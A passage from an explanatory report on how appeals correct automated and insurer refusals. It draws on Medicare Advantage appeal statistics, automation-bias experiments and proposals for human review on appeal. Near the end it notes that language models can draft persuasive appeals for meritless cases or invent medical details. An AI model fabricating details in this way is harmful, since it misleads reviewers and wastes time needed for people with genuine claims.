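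The share of refusals appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS Health, although the same federal rules apply to both. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, so it may refuse different kinds of requests. Insurers can also make appealing easier or harder through their letters, forms and phone lines.

The table adds figures from other programs. The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The figures for nursing homes and long-term care hospitals come from two reports by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog: *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute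 Care*.

| Refusals of treatment | Period | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing homes | June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | June 2024 | – | 36% |
| Traditional Medicare | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | – | 67% |
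| Medicaid plans run by private insurers, largest insurers | 2025 | – | 47% |
| Private plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, largest insurers | 2025 | – | 43% |

The 2025 figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the difference between 80.7 and 67 percent does not show that reviewers became stricter.

### What a high success rate can show

It would be a mistake to conclude from the 2024 figures that four in five of all the refusals were wrong. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal, s the share of appeals that succeed, and u the error rate among refusals that nobody appeals. If reviewers always reach the right answer, the error rate among all refusals is

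e = a × s + (1 − a) × u

With the 2024 figures, this is 0.093 + 0.885u. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 9 percent, if every unchallenged refusal was right, to about 98 percent, if every one was wrong. Narrowing this range requires examining refusals that nobody appealed, because the appeals contain no information about u.

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), investigators at the HHS Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 250 refusals to authorize treatment. Fifteen of the largest insurers had issued them in one week of June 2019, and the investigators excluded some that did not fit the study. Experts in Medicare's rules read the files, and physicians checked the cases that depended on medical need. The investigators estimated that 13 percent of the refusals were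 for treatment that met Medicare's rules. Yet an earlier report by the same office had found that insurers overturned about 75 percent of the refusals that people appealed, a figure that also includes refusals to pay for past treatment.

Both figures can be right, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, especially if a doctor tells them the insurer has made a mistake. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 130 were wrong by Medicare's rules. Three months later, insurers had reversed only 30 because the requests had met the rules all along, so about 100 wrong refusals still stood.

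An insurer might dispute the 13 percent. In some of these refusals, insurers applied their own medical criteria, such as requiring an x-ray before a more advanced scan, and the official guidance was too vague for the investigators to tell whether this was allowed. Successful appeals are also an imperfect measure of error. A doctor may have left a document out of the original request and sent it with the appeal. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that rejects an appeal must also send the case to an independent reviewer. If that reviewer disagrees, the plan's official quality rating suffers, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests that insurers may sometimes prefer to grant the appeal for this reason.

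A success rate close to 100 percent is more informative. Insurers overturned 95 percent of the appealed refusals of skilled nursing care, and UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 percent of its own, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If people with weak cases had also been appealing, more of them would have lost, so many patients who came close to appealing but didn't would probably have won too. The investigators were also concerned about these patients. A regulator with time to read only a few hundred files should start with theirs.

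However, a low success rate on appeal does not prove that an insurer's refusals are correct. An insurer that could predict who would appeal could approve those people's strong requests and refuse equally strong ones from everyone else. Only weak appeals would remain, and nearly all of them would fail.

### Reviewers who have seen the program's answer

An appeal helps only if the reviewer is willing to change the original result. Many experiments, mostly in medicine, have tested whether people reject wrong advice from a program.

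*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

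The same figures show that both groups of radiologists overrode correct suggestions about a fifth of the time. A real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and radiologists who used it for months might learn when to distrust it.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a trial in which physicians diagnosed invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial ran from June to August 2025 and that the physicians worked in Pakistan and had all been trained to use AI. Half of them got error-free advice, while the rest got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 84.9 percent with the error-free advice and 73.3 percent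 with the flawed advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, wrong advice lowered the average score in each by about 23 points.

Giving reviewers the program's reasons may not help them correct its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently stop people from relying on wrong recommendations and occasionally make them trust those recommendations more.

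The experiment closest to the decisions in welfare, credit and hiring involved 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research center asked them to make lending or hiring decisions with advice from either a program that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The staff often overruled the program, following its advice in 55 percent of cases, but they did not overrule it more often when it discriminated. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the European Commission's summary. A bank that wants its reviewers to correct discrimination therefore has to tell them that they may overrule the program, and on what grounds.

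Whether reviewers see an automated assessment before or after making their own judgment also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with witness statements and an assessment of the defendant's guilt that supposedly came from an AI system. The assessment matched the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw the assessment before judging guilt, and the others judged first. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when participants saw them before judging.

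Public agencies usually show reviewers the automated assessment before they judge the case themselves. In Catalonia, prison officials use a program called RisCanvi to estimate how likely inmates are to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that the officials disagree with the program only 3.2 percent of the time. Only 18 percent of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend.

Someone reviewing an appeal is in a better position than most of these participants, because the affected person has pointed to a possible mistake and may have sent evidence. In the investigators' Medicare sample, whenever an insurer had refused a request that met the rules and someone appealed, the insurer reversed the refusal. There were few such cases, but they suggest that reviewers can correct errors well when written rules define the right answer and a doctor supplies the records. Reviewers would have less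 to guide them in an appeal against a prediction that someone will default on a loan.

It is harder to hide the program's answer from someone reviewing an appeal, because an appeal against a refusal reveals the refusal. An agency could remove the old decision from some appealed files and mix them with new applications, so that the caseworker doesn't know which are appeals. It could also include files whose correct answer is known, some wrongly refused and some rightly refused, to measure how often its reviewers correct mistakes and how often they introduce them.

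### After a successful appeal

A cancer patient in the investigators' sample needed a scan to show how far her disease had spread. Her insurer refused it, and her doctor took five weeks to get the refusal reversed. The physicians who read the file found that the original request already contained enough evidence. The insurer would count this as a successful appeal, even though the reversal could not undo the delay.

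Money is easier to restore, but repayment does not make up for the weeks without it, as the pensioners in New Zealand found. To see what appeals achieve, a regulator would need to know who won, how long each appeal took and what the person lost in the meantime.

As with Robodebt, correcting one person's decision can leave the fault in place. In another case in the sample, an insurer's software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and refused a payment of $108. The insurer found the mistake only after the investigators asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests. If the therapist had appealed and an employee had paid the $108 without looking for the cause, those requests might have stayed unpaid.

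### Feeling heard and getting the right answer

Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, in *What's the Appeal?* (2022), asked people to choose between different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision about them. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They thought a review was fair if it gave them a good chance of winning, was based on a full understanding of their situation and treated them with dignity.

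Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested some of these features separately in 2023, with 267 people who read about an automated loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. Adding human oversight had no detectable effect, a result that *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also highlights. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Lyons and colleagues, because people may care a lot about who reads their own appeal even if they care little whether an employee watches over the system in general.

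*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that people who want to contest a decision also need to know why the organization built and adopted the system. This information would have been useful to the Arkansas recipients who challenged how the state had adopted its formula for care hours, but someone with a wrong debt in her record needs it much less.

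These studies measure what people think of a procedure, and a procedure can seem fair without correcting many mistakes. A bank could give every refused applicant a friendly 20-minute call with an employee who almost always upholds the program's decision. Applicants might well rate that call above an automatic check of their records that corrected twice as many errors but gave them no one to talk to. Being heard has value of its own, as the Supreme Court recognized, but a bank should not use satisfaction scores as evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

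### Using human reviewers only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose letting a program make the first decision and bringing in a person only if someone appeals. They write mainly about medicine, with examples such as allocating donated organs, but intend the idea to apply to lending and other fields.

They argue that having experts read only the disputed files would lower costs. They also argue that people can make a program's decisions worse, and that human judgment is most useful for unusual facts that the program doesn't consider. For instance, a program that allocates kidneys may take distance into account, but a reviewer could notice that a patient in Hawaii is so far from most donors that the usual rule works badly for him.

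A calculation with invented figures supports the point about making decisions worse. Suppose reviewers correct 60 percent of wrong refusals but also overturn 10 percent of right ones. If they review 1,000 refusals and 100 are wrong, they correct 60 mistakes and make 90 new ones. If they review only 100 appeals and half of those refusals are wrong, they correct 30 mistakes and make five. Review improves accuracy when

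p × q > (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong, q the share of those that reviewers correct, and f the share of right refusals that they overturn. With these figures, p has to be above about 14 percent. The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious, though. Giving home care to someone who narrowly fails to qualify costs the state money, while refusing it to someone who can't get out of bed alone could put her in danger.

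Like suspension on request, the proposal helps only people who appeal, and in the calculation it leaves 70 of the 100 wrong refusals uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that those who appeal may be the people with the most money and skill, and suggest free "appeal assistants" for everyone else. But they also say designers could consider fees, penalties for frivolous appeals, or letting reviewers choose which appeals to hear. Like the duty to repay food stamps after losing a hearing, these measures would discourage good appeals as well as weak ones.

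They expect appeals to reveal facts that developers can use to improve the program, and think a central team could spot patterns that are invisible in any one case. Their example is a health program that estimated patients' needs from their past costs, and so gave Black patients less help than equally ill white patients. But developers should be careful about retraining a program on appeals alone, since people who appeal are not typical of everyone it refuses.

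The proposal does not specify whether a decision should wait for the appeal, and some of its examples depend on the answer. If a patient wins an appeal over a kidney after surgeons have given it to someone else, he can no longer receive it. Reviewing decisions only on appeal is much easier to defend when the decision can be suspended or the loss repaired.

### Reviewing decisions that nobody has challenged

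Cohen and colleagues object that having people review every decision would lose much of the benefit of automation. In Medicare Advantage, reviewers would have had to re-examine 4.1 million refusals in 2024, when people appealed only about 470,000.

Medicare Advantage uses automatic review more sparingly, only after an insurer has rejected a first appeal. (The fast review of decisions to end hospital or nursing care is separate.) No one has to file a second appeal, and the insurer knows that an outsider will read any refusal it upholds. The federal watchdog has suggested that this may be why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more refusals than insurers in Medicaid and the federal marketplace, where such review is not automatic. The comparison is only weak evidence, because the programs also differ in their patients and in the treatments that need approval.

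Even asking for a file can prompt a correction. One insurer in the 2019 sample refused to cover a drug, saying it had no record that the patient had taken the drug before, although it already had that record. It reversed the refusal after the investigators asked for the case file. A regulator might get similar results at little expense by requesting the files on a few hundred unchallenged refusals each month, without announcing in advance which ones.

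An agency could review the most harmful decisions automatically, as the break-even calculation suggests, along with all appeals and a random sample of the rest. The sample would let it estimate u, the error rate that appeals cannot reveal. If u were high, the agency would have good reason to reopen the other unchallenged decisions.

### Appeals that people write with AI

Language models have reduced the time and skill needed to write an appeal. Fight Health Insurance, a free website that the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, drafts an appeal from a patient's denial letter. Such tools could help the people the Supreme Court worried about in *Goldberg*, who could not write well enough to argue on paper.

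People appealed 7.5 percent of Medicare refusals in 2019, 11.7 percent in 2023 and 11.5 percent in 2024. These figures do not yet show a surge, but they stop at 2024 and do not record who or what wrote each appeal. If AI tools led people to appeal half of all refusals, and refusals stayed at their 2024 level, insurers would face about two million appeals a year, more than four times as many as in 2024.

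If the tools led more people to appeal, the success rate would probably fall, because people with weaker cases would appeal too. Reviewers could still correct more mistakes, so a lower rate would not mean that the tools had failed. Suppose 130 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 100 people appeal and 50 of them were wrongly refused, half the appeals deserve to succeed, and reviewers can correct up to 50 mistakes. If 500 people appeal and 110 of them were wrongly refused, only 22 percent of the appeals deserve to succeed, but reviewers can correct up to 110 mistakes.

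How many errors reviewers would correct depends on how much time they have for each file. A language model can write three persuasive pages about a case with no merit, or invent a medical detail that a reviewer has to check. A short form on which people state which fact is wrong and where the proof is would save reviewers time and serve most people better than a long letter. The agency could also use software to group appeals that dispute the same fact or rule, and correct a common fault for everyone at once.

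When appeals arrive faster than reviewers can read them, who loses money from the delay depends on whether the benefit continues until the hearing. If it does, as with food stamps, the agency keeps paying and has a reason to hire more reviewers. If the decision takes effect immediately, the agency saves money for as long as the appeal is waiting, and the affected person goes without the benefit.
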